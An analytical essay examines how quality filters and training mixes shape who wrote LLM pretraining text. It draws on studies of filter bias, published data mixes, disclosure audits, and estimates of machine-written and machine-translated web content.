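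Llama was instructed to add one point at a time. A page earns its third point if it is coherent and introduces ideas relevant to school curricula. Detailed reasoning is mentioned only for the fifth point, so a page can pass the filter without it. The instructions also focus on primary and grade school, because the team didn't want high ratings to go mainly to very technical pages such as summaries of research papers. A philosopher's article for other philosophers could therefore score lower than a teenager's clear explanation of photosynthesis.

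Both of the newer filters are still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its model's training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that the makers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 filtered their private corpora in a similar way, which is some evidence about text outsiders can't inspect.

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) combine the DCLM classifier with a second one. They compared about a million web pages with the practice questions from nine standard tests of language models, then trained the second classifier to recognise pages like the tenth that matched most closely. A page stays in the corpus if it scores well on either classifier. This left 50 billion tokens from one crawl, compared with 40 billion under the original DCLM method. Developers choose these filters because they improve test scores, and any effect on who wrote the remaining text is a by-product.

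### High school newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a filter favours educated communities. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description and trained it to distinguish reference material from Common Crawl. The reference material contained 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of e-books and an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, and the Common Crawl sample contained 240 million words. The filter scores a text by the probability that it belongs with the reference material. It classified new text correctly 92% of the time.

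To get writing of one kind from places that differ in wealth and schooling, they then downloaded articles from US school newspapers whose websites used the same template. They kept 910,000 articles that 1,410 high schools had published between 2010 and 2019. For 968 of these schools, they could match the newspaper's average score to census data and school records.

The next table shows how the average score changes with each feature when the others stay the same. The figures for rural areas and local schooling are the published results rescaled to larger differences.

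| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 60% of local adults have a degree instead of 20% | +2.4 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |
| Local homes worth twice as much | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Local schooling raises the score only a little, but its effect adds to those of school size, home values and urban location. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county and another is in an entirely rural one. The urban school has four times as many students, nearby homes are worth four times as much, and 60% of local adults have a degree instead of 20%. Its newspaper would score about 12.5 points higher. The separate figure for schooling understates how much higher newspapers from educated areas score in practice, because those areas also tend to be richer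 and more urban.

Together, these features explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample leaves out schools that used other websites or had no online newspaper, and teachers probably shaped some of the articles. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of text, such as social media.

The subject of an article made a bigger difference. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, a difference larger than the gap between the two schools. Pieces about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

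### Accuracy, essay marks and literary prizes

Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the filter's scores agree with people's judgments of quality. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Unreliable outlets may well employ graduates, so the filter could favour educated writers without favouring careful ones.

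A second check used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Essays with high marks scored about 8 points above essays with low marks. The essay question made a far bigger difference. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel essays tended to draw on personal experience.

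The last check used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, an American award for journalism and literature. Prizewinning poetry and plays scored lower than prizewinning novels and nonfiction, and even lower than the self-published novels in BookCorpus. Although each of these standards is open to dispute, since prize juries and examiners have biases too, the filter's scores conflict with three quite different ones, so a high score is poor evidence that the writing is accurate or skilful.

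### Which occupations ten filters keep

The school newspaper study tested one filter on teenagers' writing. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on a random page from each website in AboutMe, a collection of sites whose owners describe themselves. Six were quality filters and four were programs that check whether a page is in English. For most filters, they looked at which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10%, and which would be lost if a developer removed only the bottom-scoring 10%.

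The table gives examples for five of the quality filters. If a filter treated all roles alike, every percentage would be close to 10.

| Reference texts | Roles with many pages in the top tenth (%) | Roles with many pages in the bottom tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | Correspondent 38, essayist 34 | Home inspector 33, realtor 24 |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developer 43, data scientist 35 | Home inspector 31, realtor 26 |
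| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent 32, mayor 30 | Quilter 25, home inspector 24 |
| Wikipedia, using a classifier | Soprano 33, composer 31 | Wedding planner 21, dental assistant 20 |
| Wikipedia, using a model that predicts the next word | Law clerk 30, litigator 26 | Jewellery designer 17, fashion designer 15 |

Some of these results fit the view that quality filters favour educated writers. Historians, data scientists and litigators usually have degrees, and all five filters gave somewhat lower scores to pages from people in less prestigious occupations, though Lucy and colleagues describe that relationship as small.

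Subject matter explains the pattern better than schooling does. Pages by sopranos and composers score well under a Wikipedia classifier because Wikipedia has many articles about music. Game developers' pages score well when the reference texts are pages that Reddit users liked. Home inspectors' pages score badly under four of the five filters, probably because few encyclopedia articles or popular links are about damp and roof repairs. Lucy and colleagues also found that pages with more of an occupation's own vocabulary scored higher if the filter favoured that occupation, but scored the same or lower if the filter disfavoured it.

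They then compared how much the score depended on the website's topic, the region its owner came from and whether the owner was a person or an organisation. Topic often had the strongest effect, especially for the quality classifiers. Longer pages also scored higher on eight of the nine filters that use a trained program.

The sixth quality filter, which Google's DeepMind used for its Gopher model, is a set of simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words. It removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors' pages. The researchers read examples from the topics that filters removed most, such as fashion and online shops, and found product names and specifications. Some of the pages had probably been mostly pictures.

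Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages with all ten filters, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many of them sell things.

The language filters give some support to the narrow-group view. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, even though every page had already passed a basic test for English. Some of these pages mixed English with another language or gave a translation, and others contained names that the filters mistook for foreign text. A filter can therefore remove a bilingual Taiwanese engineer's page for reasons unrelated to the engineer's schooling or care. Lucy and colleagues found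 no significant link between a country's scores and its national income, so the filters don't simply favour rich countries.

### Genres before and after filtering

AboutMe covers older filters, and only websites whose owners describe themselves. Wettig and colleagues ran the two newer filters on their whole sample of 200 billion tokens. For each filter, they took the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, then measured the mix of genres. The table uses the same four groups as before.

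| Group or genre | Unfiltered (%) | FineWeb-Edu filter (%) | DCLM filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edited exposition** | **21.9** | **45.3** | **26.7** |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| **Organisations' and sales pages** | **27.5** | **14.4** | **7.0** |
| **Individuals' informal writing** | **35.0** | **22.2** | **42.6** |
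| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| **Other** | **15.7** | **18.2** | **23.3** |

The FineWeb-Edu filter doubles the share of edited exposition, mainly by keeping knowledge articles and academic writing. The DCLM filter removes even more of the sales pages, but it raises the share of informal writing more than that of edited exposition. Comment sections rise from 8.3% to 12.4%, and question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 2.6%, as one would expect from a filter trained partly on popular Reddit answers. The filter has little effect on the share of edited exposition because a large cut in news offsets much of the gain in the category's other three genres.

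Both filters cut news, which fits poorly with the view that quality filters favour educated writers, because journalists are a common example of such writers. The older filters favoured news. In AboutMe, the three filters trained on pages linked on Reddit or Wikipedia put between 27% and 32% of pages from news and media sites in their top tenth. Developers' idea of a good page seems to have shifted from news articles to lessons and helpful answers.

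Developers who discard 85% of a corpus also lose a lot of careful writing, even if the filter raises its share of the remaining text. The 200 billion tokens contained about 5.4 billion tokens of academic writing. The FineWeb-Edu selection kept 2.9 billion, or 54%, and the DCLM selection kept 27%. The two selections kept only 11% and 7% of the news articles, respectively.

These percentages are for the top 15% of one sample. They may differ in the released FineWeb-Edu and DCLM corpora, which used stricter cut-offs on other collections of pages. A stricter cut-off could shift the mix further towards the genres each filter scores highly.

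### Graduates' share after filtering

The earlier estimate for the unfiltered web assumed that graduates wrote all of the edited exposition and half of individuals' informal writing. The same assumptions give these results after filtering.

| Text that graduates wrote, as a percentage of all tokens | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited exposition | 21.9 | 45.3 | 26.7 |
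| Half of informal writing | 17.5 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| Total before counting other text | 39.4 | 56.4 | 48.0 |

In text selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter, the estimated share written by graduates exceeds half before we count any company pages, tutorials or lists. This estimate relies on a generous assumption about edited exposition, which now affects the total more because knowledge articles are the second largest genre. If graduates wrote only 61% of these articles, their share of Wikipedia's editors in 2011, the total would fall to about 50.5%. Graduates also wrote some of the uncounted text, so they probably still wrote most of the filtered text.

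With the DCLM filter, graduates would need to have written only about 7% of the remaining text to reach half of the total. That figure depends heavily on how much of the informal writing they wrote. If they wrote only a third of it, they would need to have written about 30% of the remaining text. The filters may also favour graduates within a genre, for example by choosing the better-educated bloggers. Evidence from the school newspapers suggests that GPT-3's filter has a modest tilt of this kind.

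If the claim is only that educated people wrote most of the text, filtering makes it likely for one popular filter and plausible for the other. Filtering gives less support to the claim that most of the text is carefully written, because edited exposition stays below half with both filters. Adding every tutorial brings the share to 52% with the FineWeb-Edu filter, but only to 32% with the DCLM filter.

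### Textbook subjects and educated authors

A filter could raise graduates' share of the training text by favouring signs of education in how people write, or subjects that graduates tend to write about. Only the first would give much reason to expect the filter to favour thoughtful writing on other subjects too, including moral ones.

Wettig and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these possibilities. They measured the mix of topics and genres in each filter's selection, then picked random pages from the sample in the same proportions. A model trained on these random pages could benefit from the filter's choice of topics and genres, but not from its choice of particular pages. The mix alone gave 84% of the average improvement on nine tests for the FineWeb-Edu filter and 35% for the DCLM filter.

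Most of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit therefore seems to come from selecting certain kinds of page, such as science articles, rather than the best-written pages of each kind. The DCLM filter relies more on differences between pages with the same topic and genre, which could include clarity but also a chatty question-and-answer style. The experiment measured test scores and not authorship, so it can't show whether either filter picks better-educated authors within a genre.

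The FineWeb-Edu filter changes the mix of topics a lot. Science and technology rise from 4.1% of the tokens to 15.8%, and health rises from 6.5% to 14.3%, while entertainment falls from 8.1% to 1.6%. Such changes can bring in many authors with degrees even if the filter doesn't detect education, because researchers and doctors write about science and health. The filter is likely to keep a chemistry professor's writing about chemistry but drop the same professor's blog about divorce.

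*The FineWeb Datasets* compares models trained on FineWeb with models trained on its filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on research papers and Wikipedia's philosophy articles but worse on Reddit, where perplexity rose from 24 to 30. Perplexity also rose from 247 to 575 on a set of tweets in African American English, and from 99 to 192 on a matching set labelled as white. The filter makes a model worse at informal English in general, but perplexity rose proportionally more for Black speakers' English. This supports the view that filters favour a narrow group of writers, although short tweets are very unlike the web pages in either corpus.

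The pages relevant to the moral argument are mostly about politics, religion, social life, literature (which includes philosophy), or crime and law. The FineWeb-Edu filter barely changes these topics' combined share of tokens, from 25.5% to 26.0%. But it reduces the share for social life, which covers family, friends and relationships, from 4.8% to 1.3%, and raises the share for religion from 4.8% to 8.1%. The DCLM filter raises the combined share to 33.5%, mostly by increasing the shares for politics and literature, and leaves social life at 4.4%.

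The filter that most favours edited exposition thus removes much of the writing about how people treat those close to them. The DCLM filter keeps more text on subjects that call for moral judgment, but also more comment threads. Neither filter scores a page higher for considering an objection. Developers have built a filter for careful reasoning in mathematics. *EngGPT2* describes FineMath, a collection of web pages that a classifier selected for clear logic and step-by-step solutions. A similar filter for moral writing would have to rate how well an author handles reasons and objections, which is harder to judge than the steps of an algebra problem.

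## How much each source counts in the final training mix

After filtering pages for quality, developers choose how often the model trains on the ones they keep. The Olmo 3 team, for example, trained its model on its program code about three times over but used only 55% as many tokens of web text as it had available. Whether educated writers' text makes up most of what a model learns from depends on these choices.

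### How repetition changes a source's share

A source's effective share is its number of tokens times the number of passes the model makes over it, divided by the sum of the same product for all the sources. If source *i* has *t* tokens and the model makes *e* passes over it, its effective share *s* is:

$$s_i = \frac{t_i e_i}{\sum_j t_j e_j}$$

If a developer uses a random half of the web pages once each, the model makes half a pass over that source. In the invented corpus below, the developer repeats a small encyclopedia five times.

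| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus | Passes | Tokens in training (billions) | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 900 | 90% | 0.5 | 450 | 66% |
| Books | 90 | 9% | 2 | 180 | 26% |
| Encyclopedia | 10 | 1% | 5 | 50 | 7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | | 680 | 100% |

The encyclopedia's share rises sevenfold, partly because the model trains on it five times and partly because it trains on only half of the web pages. The encyclopedia is still a small part of the mix.

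A real encyclopedia usually has an even smaller share, because real corpora are much larger. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list the tokens and passes for every source used to train the model Soofi S. They planned five passes over a cleaned copy of the English Wikipedia, which has about 10 billion tokens. The resulting 50 billion tokens make up 0.2% of the mix for the first phase of training.

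If developers repeated Wikipedia a hundred times, the model would gain little from most of the repeats. *Olmo 3* cites earlier research finding that the benefit shrinks quickly after a handful of passes, and its developers limited any web page to seven passes. So effective share probably overstates how much a model learns from a source it sees many times.

### How developers choose the weights

The Olmo 3 team tested different mixes on small models, each with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 3 billion tokens. The team looked for the mix that would train models to best predict the correct answers to a set of test questions. This search greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software pages in the web text. When the team changed the tests to emphasise coding or general knowledge, the best mix changed too.

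Within each web topic, the team repeated the pages its quality filter scored highest. In one illustration, it drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. The web documents in the final mix average about 1,430 tokens, compared with 840 in the pool they came from, so the selection also favours long pages.

Like the Olmo 3 team, Droste and colleagues chose sources for their effect on test scores. They kept the English part of their mix fixed and compared 12 versions of the rest, most of them entirely German. They trained a small model on 100 billion tokens of each and picked the version with the best average rank on four measures of English and German performance. That version combined web pages, PDFs, newspapers, openly licensed text and machine translations.

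### From GPT-3 to recent mixes

OpenAI gave the sources it favoured much more weight when it trained GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues published the training mix in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Filtered Common Crawl pages made up about 82% of the tokens OpenAI collected but only 60% of the mix. Pages linked from Reddit supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. Wikipedia was only about 0.6% of the collected text, but training went through it 3.4 times.

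The next table gives the mixes of four recent models as percentages of tokens. The figures for A.X K1 and A.X K2, both Korean models, come from SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report*. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Model and stage | Tokens (trillions) | Web | Encyclopedias | Books | Papers and PDFs | Code and mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
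| Olmo 3, main stage | 5.93 | 76.1 | 0.04 | – | 14.4 | 9.5 | – |
| Olmo 3, second stage | 0.10 | 27.5 | – | – | 5.0 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| A.X K1, stage 1 | 7.00 | 53.4 | 14.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| A.X K1, stage 2 | 1.66 | 39.8 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| A.X K1, stage 3 | 0.60 | 33.3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 34.7 | 23.6 |
| A.X K2, stage 1 | 6.40 | 69.9 | – | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| A.X K2, stage 2 | 1.40 | 25.8 | – | 3.7 | 14.6 | 18.8 | 37.0 |
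| A.X K2, stage 3A | 0.22 | 12.4 | – | 1.8 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 69.7 |
| A.X K2, stages 3B and 3C | 0.14 | 10.5 | – | 1.5 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 74.4 |
| Soofi S, phase 1 | 20.00 | 50.3 | 0.2 | – | 7.8 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Soofi S, phase 2 | 6.58 | 36.4 | 0.3 | – | 6.1 | 21.6 | 35.6 |
| Soofi S, phase 3 | 0.10 | 15.3 | – | – | – | 8.6 | 76.1 |

"Other" is mainly questions and answers, sample instructions with responses, and worked examples of reasoning or of using software tools. For Soofi S it also includes all the German text, so that model's web figures cover only English. The A.X K2 and Soofi S percentages describe the planned mixes, and the models didn't always train on exactly the planned amount. The table omits a final Olmo 3 stage of 50 to 100 billion tokens, which trains the model on long documents.

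Wikipedia makes up far less of Olmo 3's main training mix than of GPT-3's. Even combined with the textbook site Wikibooks, its share is about 70 times smaller. The amount of text also fell, from roughly 10 billion tokens, counting repeats, to 2.5 billion. The Olmo 3 team left some of its Wikipedia text out of the main mix entirely. It thinks that small sources, even valuable ones, may have little effect during the main stage and are better kept for later.

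A.X K1 seems to be an exception, because encyclopedias make up 14.8% of its first training stage. That is about a trillion tokens, or as much text as 100 copies of the English Wikipedia. Even with editions in other languages, human-edited encyclopedias could hardly supply that much without extreme repetition. But SK Telecom also used a language model to rewrite Korean web pages, and one of the prompts was for Wikipedia-style text. Much of the encyclopedia category is therefore probably machine-written. In the first stage of A.X K2, encyclopedias are part of a group of minor sources that together make up 0.7%.

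Other labels are also hard to compare across models. The share of academic papers in the first stage rose from 0.7% for A.X K1 to 16.7% for A.X K2. This could be a real change in the mix, a change in how the company sorts its sources, or both. The A.X K2 category also includes a small number of patents and legal documents.

### Why short final stages can mislead

The web's share falls at every stage in all four runs. The drop is largest for A.X K2, from 69.9% to 10.5%, but the final figure understates how much web text the model trained on, because the last two stages account for only 4% of its pretraining tokens. Its average web share is 60% when each stage is weighted by length, compared with 30% in a simple average of the four stages.

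By the same calculation, the web supplies 75% of the tokens for the two Olmo 3 stages listed, 50% for A.X K1 and 47% for Soofi S.

One objection to this weighting is that models may learn more from each token near the end of training. Developers usually make smaller updates to the model in the later stages, and Droste and colleagues think this helps the model retain the high-value text that developers put there. *Olmo 3* also cites evidence that models memorise most strongly towards the end. Nobody knows how much extra weight late tokens should get. The web's share of A.X K2's training would fall to half if each token after the first stage counted about 2.7 times as much as a first-stage token.

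Giving more weight to late tokens would add little support to the educated-writer view, because books and papers don't replace the web text. Together they make up 17% of A.X K2's first training stage, 18% of its second and 7% of its last. In the last stage, 57% of the mix is instructions and worked examples of reasoning and tool use, much of it generated by other language models.

### Prose without code and mathematics

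A model can't learn much about loyalty or lying from a Python script or the solution to an equation, so for the moral argument it makes sense to remove code and mathematics and look only at prose that people wrote. Code and mathematical web pages make up 9.5% of the tokens in the main Olmo 3 mix. Removing them raises the share of web text modestly, from 76% of the whole mix to 84% of the prose.

The difference is much larger for Soofi S. About 60% of the English web text in its first training phase is text that a language model rewrote, translated or turned into questions and answers. Human prose makes up about 34% of the tokens planned for that phase. This excludes the machine-processed web text, the machine-written German, the code, the mathematics, the sample instructions and the worked examples of reasoning.

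Some of the remaining prose fits the educated-writer view better than anything in the main Olmo 3 mix. Droste and colleagues bought a licence for the archives of 916 German newspapers and trade publications, which contain 193 million articles from 2010 to 2025. They planned to train on this collection twice in the first phase, making it nearly a quarter of that phase's human-written German prose but only 1.3% of all the phase's tokens. They left it out of the second phase.

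### Low and high estimates for one model

Olmo 3 is the best of the four for estimating how much of the human prose is professionally written or edited (edited exposition, books and papers combined), because its main mix is largely ordinary human text and its makers published the token count for each source. The main mix has no separate collection of books, so apart from the few in Wikibooks, books can enter only through PDFs and web pages.

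The estimates rest on five assumptions.

1. Human prose means the ordinary web pages, PDFs, arXiv papers, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks. These have 5.37 trillion tokens in the mix. Code and the separate collection of mathematical web pages don't count.
2. People wrote all of this text. In fact, some web pages come from machines.
3. The web pages have the same mix of genres as one of Wettig and colleagues' samples. The Olmo 3 team sorted its pages by topic but not by genre, so there is no direct count.
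4. Either half or all of the PDF text comes from papers, books or similar documents. The team's crawler started from academic sites and paper archives, but such sites also host forms, slides and course outlines.
5. Every token counts equally, whether the model sees it early or late, for the first time or the seventh.

The low estimate uses the genre shares of the unfiltered web and counts half of the PDF text. The middle estimate uses the shares after the DCLM filter, whose reference texts are similar to those of the Olmo 3 filter, and counts all of the PDF text. The high estimate also counts all of the PDF text but uses the shares after the FineWeb-Edu filter, which favours educational pages much more strongly than the DCLM filter does.

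| Percentage of human prose in the main Olmo 3 mix | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited exposition from web pages | 18.4 | 22.4 | 38.1 |
| PDFs, arXiv papers and Wikipedia | 8.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Total | 26.9 | 38.4 | 54.0 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. Including the second stage of Olmo 3's training would change them by less than half a percentage point, because that stage adds only about 32 billion tokens of human prose.

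Edited exposition, books and papers together therefore make up between about a quarter and just over half of the prose. The high estimate is less likely than the middle one because it uses results from a different filter, FineWeb-Edu. The Olmo 3 team gave extra weight to science topics, as that filter does, but Wettig and colleagues found that a page's topic is a poor predictor of its genre. With all the PDFs counted, edited exposition would have to make up about 40% of the web text for the total to reach half, but its share was 27% after the DCLM filter.

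The same method can estimate how much of the prose graduates wrote. If they wrote all of the edited exposition and half of individuals' informal writing, as assumed earlier, and also the papers and the counted PDFs, their share is 42% in the low case, 56% in the middle case and 63% in the high case, without counting any company pages or tutorials. Even in the low case, graduates would need to have written only about a fifth of the remaining text to reach half. The majority reading is therefore probably true of this model's human prose if it refers only to schooling.

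Much of the edited text has little to do with morals, however, because most of the PDFs come from a crawl for academic documents. News articles and nonfiction writing are more relevant, but those on the web supply only 12% to 17% of the human prose under any of the three sets of genre shares.

### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for others to repeat this calculation. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining. The audit covered only models that anyone can download, which excludes the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers used ChatGPT for a first pass through the documents, then both checked every score.

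The average release met 8.9 of the 24 criteria. The 14 releases with open training data and code averaged 16.1, while the 27 that offered little beyond the finished model averaged 5.2. Of the 41 releases, 37 met the criterion for stating the size of the corpus. Only three, all among the 14 open releases, met the criterion for stating the share of each subject area or kind of text. That criterion is strict, so a developer could publish a few broad percentages and still fail it.

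Newer releases were often less informative than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases from the same model family. The newer release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. The score for the Chinese company DeepSeek fell from 6 to 5, 4 and then 3 over three successive releases. Meta's report on the first LLaMA model listed the model's training sources and the proportion of each. Meta's later reports explain more about how the company cleaned the text but don't give a comparable list.

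New laws require some disclosure from private developers. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The official template asks for the main datasets, the overall size within a broad range, and the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a high-level description of the datasets behind generative AI systems, including whether the developer used synthetic data. Neither law requires developers to publish each source's share of the final training mix, so a reader could learn that a company used books but not whether they made up 1% or 20% of the mix.

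### Inferring a hidden mix

Researchers have tried to infer undisclosed mixes from what developers release, such as the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many tokenizers start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most common pair in a sample of text. If pairs typical of Python code come early in the order of merges, the sample probably contained a lot of Python.

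*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the mix of text used to train a tokenizer by solving for the proportions that best explain the order in which the tokenizer learned to merge common letter pairs. The method was highly accurate on tokenizers that the researchers had trained on known mixtures. Applied to commercial tokenizers, it suggested that about 60% of the training text for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. But developers train a tokenizer on a separate sample before pretraining, and the proportions in that sample can differ from those in the final mix. The method is also better at telling apart languages and code than at telling an edited essay from a blog post, because essays and blog posts have more similar letter pairs.

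Another approach is to let a model write freely and classify what it produces. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied 92 models that had been pretrained but not tuned as assistants. They gave each model only a start-of-text marker and collected 5,000 to 10,000 samples of its writing. Another language model sorted the samples into web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing. To check the sorting, a person labelled 300 documents from real corpora. The person's labels and the model's had an agreement score of 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

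For models with published mixes, the web's share of the samples had a correlation of 0.92 with its share of the training data. Models trained on more web text usually generated more of it, but the estimated percentages could still be off by more than a few points. If the method always found half the real share of web text, for example, the correlation would be perfect. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched the training data less well.

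The method is hardest to use on the models people most want to know about, because the leading companies generally offer only tuned assistants, whose writing reflects the later training as well as the original mix. Even with an untuned model, an auditor would learn the rough share of web text and books but not who wrote them.

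## Text written or translated by machines

The earlier estimates of graduates' share assume that people wrote all the ordinary prose, but chatbots wrote or edited somewhere between a tenth and a third of the English pages in the newest crawls. Some developers also have language models rewrite web pages before training. A language model produced about 30% of the text in Nemotron-CC, a 6.3-trillion-token corpus from the chip company NVIDIA.

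### Machine-translated pages

Machine translation was common on the web long before chatbots. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for it indirectly in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They took pairs of sentences from Common Crawl that have the same meaning in two languages, and joined pairs that shared a sentence into larger groups. If an English sentence had a Spanish match and a Portuguese match, all three went into one group. The groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

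A sentence that exists in eight languages is more likely to have been translated by machine than one that exists in two, because human translation is expensive. Translation quality supports this. A program that rates translations gave sentences in two languages an average score of 74.5 and those in eight or more an average of 68.3, and the pattern held for both short and long sentences.

Languages with little text on the web are affected most. On average, a translated sentence exists in four languages if it is in one of the ten largest languages, and in 8.6 if it is in one of the ten smallest. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages, but they don't give a percentage. Their figure of 57.1% is the share of sentences in their collection that exist in three or more languages, not the share of web text that machines produced.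 Every sentence in the collection has at least one translation.

English is much less affected. Only 9.4% of its sentences had a translation, and many of those must be originals rather than translations. HPLT's figure for machine translation in English was 3.3%.

The material translated into many languages also contains more conversation and opinion, which made up 40.1% of English sentences with a match in eight or more languages, compared with 22.5% of those with a match in just one other language. The researchers looked up 100 of these opinion sentences and found that most came from articles that needed little expertise or effort, on topics like deciding to be happy or being taken more seriously at work. Publishers had probably produced them to earn money from advertising. A model may therefore learn a small language partly from translations of low-effort English advice articles, which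 fits both the ordinary-web view and the narrow-group view.

The crawls in this study date from 2017 to 2020, and the program that matched the sentences favours machine translations, which could inflate the result. Newer machine translations are harder to detect. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that good machine translation remains difficult to distinguish from human translation, although detectors do better on passages of 300 tokens than on single sentences.

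Developers also translate text on purpose to train models. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes translating FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English web pages, into nine languages, which produced 1.7 trillion tokens. A small model trained on this text matched or beat well-known models such as Llama 3.2 on reasoning tasks in those languages. Such a corpus could contain more educated writing than the ordinary Welsh or Swahili web, but it would reflect the outlook of people who write in English.

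### How much of the web chatbots have written

Estimates of chatbot writing range from 10% to 50%, mainly because they measure different things.

| Study | Pages sampled | Date | Share with AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
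| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Early 2026 | 50% |

Graphite's figure includes only articles that are mainly a chatbot's work. The other figures also include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot substantially edited. All the figures are shares of pages, so the share of tokens could be higher or lower.

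Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, took the largest sample, 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026. In each snapshot, they sorted websites into six groups by how well other sites link to them, then sampled sites from each group and pages from each of those sites. They weighted the results to match the whole crawl.

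They also corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The simplest correction of this kind uses three numbers: the share of pages that the detector flags (*f*), the share of human pages that it flags by mistake (*a*) and the share of AI pages that it catches (*c*). The true share of AI pages, *p*, is then:

$$p = \frac{f - a}{c - a}$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version that lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. They estimated false alarms from snapshots made before 2022, when chatbots had written almost nothing on the web. Their main detector, the free version of Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English pages from that period. It caught about 72% of English texts known to come from language models but only 36% of those in other languages.

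Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same free detector as Visokay and colleagues on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots, but put the share of pages with AI writing at 10%, compared with their 33%. Pew didn't correct for AI pages the detector missed. If the detector caught 72% of AI pages and raised false alarms on 1% of human pages, as it seemed to in Pew's oldest samples, the true share would be nearly 13%. Pew also kept short pages, while Visokay and colleagues dropped the 42% of pages with too little text. If none of those short pages contain AI writing, the corrected share among longer pages would be about 22%.

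That still leaves a gap of 11 points. Some of it may come from the cut-off score, which each team set differently. The second detector that Visokay and colleagues used did no better than chance on web pages, according to their own model. Their margin of error for English pages is less than one point either way, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

Studies of new pages find a higher share of machine-written text than studies of whole crawls, because most pages in a crawl are old. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, and ran a commercial version of Pangram on the longest paragraph of each page. Pew Research Center's similar figure for newer pages is less reliable, because the center found a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages may not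 be typical.

For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite averaged the results of three commercial AI detectors on 55,400 articles. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed fewer than 2% of the test articles that Graphite generated with chatbots, though nobody had edited those test articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing, which complicates any count.

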